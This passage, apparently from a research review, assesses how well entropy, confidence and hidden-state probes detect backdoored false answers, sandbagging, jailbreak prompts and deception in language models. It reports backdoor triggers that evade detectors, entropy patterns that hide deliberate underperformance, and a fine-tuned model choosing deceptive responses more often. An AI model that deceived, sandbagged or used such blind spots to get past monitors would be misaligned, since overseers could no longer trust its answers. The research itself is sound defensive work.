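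Both kinds of measure failed on some models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. Earlier work had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the message contained an irrelevant detail, such as a female name. With that trigger, Qwen2.5-72B's average reported belief in its false answers was 0.866. Commitment, belief and token confidence all had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56.

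A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so the false answers had little room to vary. Asad and colleagues add that these models behave as if they believe the false answers, in which case the answers aren't lies under the MASK definition. The outcome is just as bad for an overseer, because a falsehood that a model was trained to give under certain conditions looks like a fact stated with confidence.

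Asad and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for probes on hidden states, but those figures come from a different experiment, which tested whether Qwen3-32B could recognise deceptive responses after fine-tuning. They don't show that probes would catch the backdoor. The researchers also cite 2026 work by Cooney and colleagues, in which detectors based on hidden states and on log-probabilities both performed much worse when the lies came from training instead of a prompt.

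### Deliberate underperformance

There is little evidence on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Kumar planned to build a dataset of questions that a model answered correctly under an honest prompt and wrongly under a prompt to underperform. Of up to 2,000 questions per model, at most one met both conditions. The models may have ignored the instruction to underperform, or the questions may have been too hard for them.

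Sandbagging would be hard to detect from entropy even in a simple case. On a question with four options, a model that guesses evenly among them has an entropy of 1.386 nats. A model that knows the answer and avoids it by choosing evenly among the other three has an entropy of 1.099 nats, which looks like partial ignorance. One that always picks the same wrong option has an entropy of 0, which looks like a learned misconception. Accuracy would be more informative, since a model that never picks the right option does worse than chance.

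Hidden objectives are even harder to test because a model may pursue one only in particular situations. The backdoored models come closest to having one among these experiments, but they give a fixed response to a cue and have no goal to plan around.

### Hidden states and jailbreak prompts

Hidden states can describe jailbreak prompts in much more detail than entropy can. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) stacked the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional array whose dimensions were prompts, token positions and the numbers in a hidden state. They then used a tensor decomposition to summarise the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns. Each prompt's weights on these patterns gave 20 numbers per layer, which a small classifier used to label the prompt as a jailbreak or benign.

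The classifier did well on all eight models, often from the early layers. Three, including GPT-J, were base models with no training to refuse, so the signal can't depend on a conflict between obeying and refusing. It probably reflects the distinctive form of the prompts, most of which used personas or told the model to ignore its rules. The labels recorded the type of prompt, not whether the jailbreak worked.

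Kadali and Papalexakis also used the signal to block jailbreaks in a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal behaviour had been removed. They skipped any layer where the classifier's jailbreak probability exceeded 0.7. Of 100 jailbreaks, 78 produced no harmful answer, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal answer. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 benign answers.

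Incoherent or truncated text counted as a successful defence, so the 78 don't show that the model regained the ability to refuse. The results also include no entropy baseline and no success rate for the same prompts without the intervention. Tehabsim and colleagues made the nearest comparison, in which a linear probe did much better than a perplexity filter, but perplexity describes the prompt, not the model's uncertainty about its answer.

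### Recognising harm and refusing

A model's hidden states can differ between harmful and safe requests even when the model answers the harmful ones. Luo and colleagues used attention features to separate harmful from safe prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.957 on each of five models. One of those models, Mistral, still answered 68% of plainly worded harmful requests from another dataset. The classifier may have relied on topic, and the features it used don't necessarily influence whether the model answers.

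The researchers also checked several explanations for why their harmfulness score ranked successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B below failed ones. Of the 95 requests that Llama refused in plain form, 23 succeeded as jailbreaks. The score still generally ranked these 23 below the ones that failed, with an AUROC for success of 0.254. The plain requests showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.128, although only five of them succeeded. Adjusting for the way long prompts dilute attention didn't remove the reversal.

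The AUROC of each model's own harmfulness score for predicting attack success was 0.078 on Qwen and 0.470 on Mistral. Across seven published attacks on Llama, it ranged from 0.19 for GCG to 0.48 for both PAIR and an attack that fills the prompt with examples. No attack gave an AUROC clearly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Harmfulness scores are therefore uninformative or misleading predictors of attack success.

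Luo and colleagues hypothesize that jailbreaks weaken the features that mark a request as harmful while separately changing whatever controls compliance, but their tests don't identify the cause. The hypothesis would fit the finding in *Furina* that output uncertainty rises while internal safety signals fall. If it is right, entropy might detect some borderline attacks that a harmfulness score misses, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

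The label used in training matters as much as access to hidden states. Luo and colleagues' classifier, trained on actual outcomes, reached an AUROC of 0.875 on a type of jailbreak it hadn't seen. On WildJailbreak prompts it reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Collecting outcome labels requires running attacks on the model in question and relying on a judge to label the responses, and the study's three automated judges agreed poorly with one another.

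Asad and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising deception and avoiding it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 unethical choices, then showed it pairs of its own responses and asked which it would be more likely to give. On DeceptionBench, it picked the deceptive one 73.5% of the time, up from 31.0% before training. It still labelled 95% to 99% of deceptive responses as deceptive when asked about them one at a time. Among items it answered deceptively both before and after training, the share it said it could defend very firmly rose from 5% to 40%.
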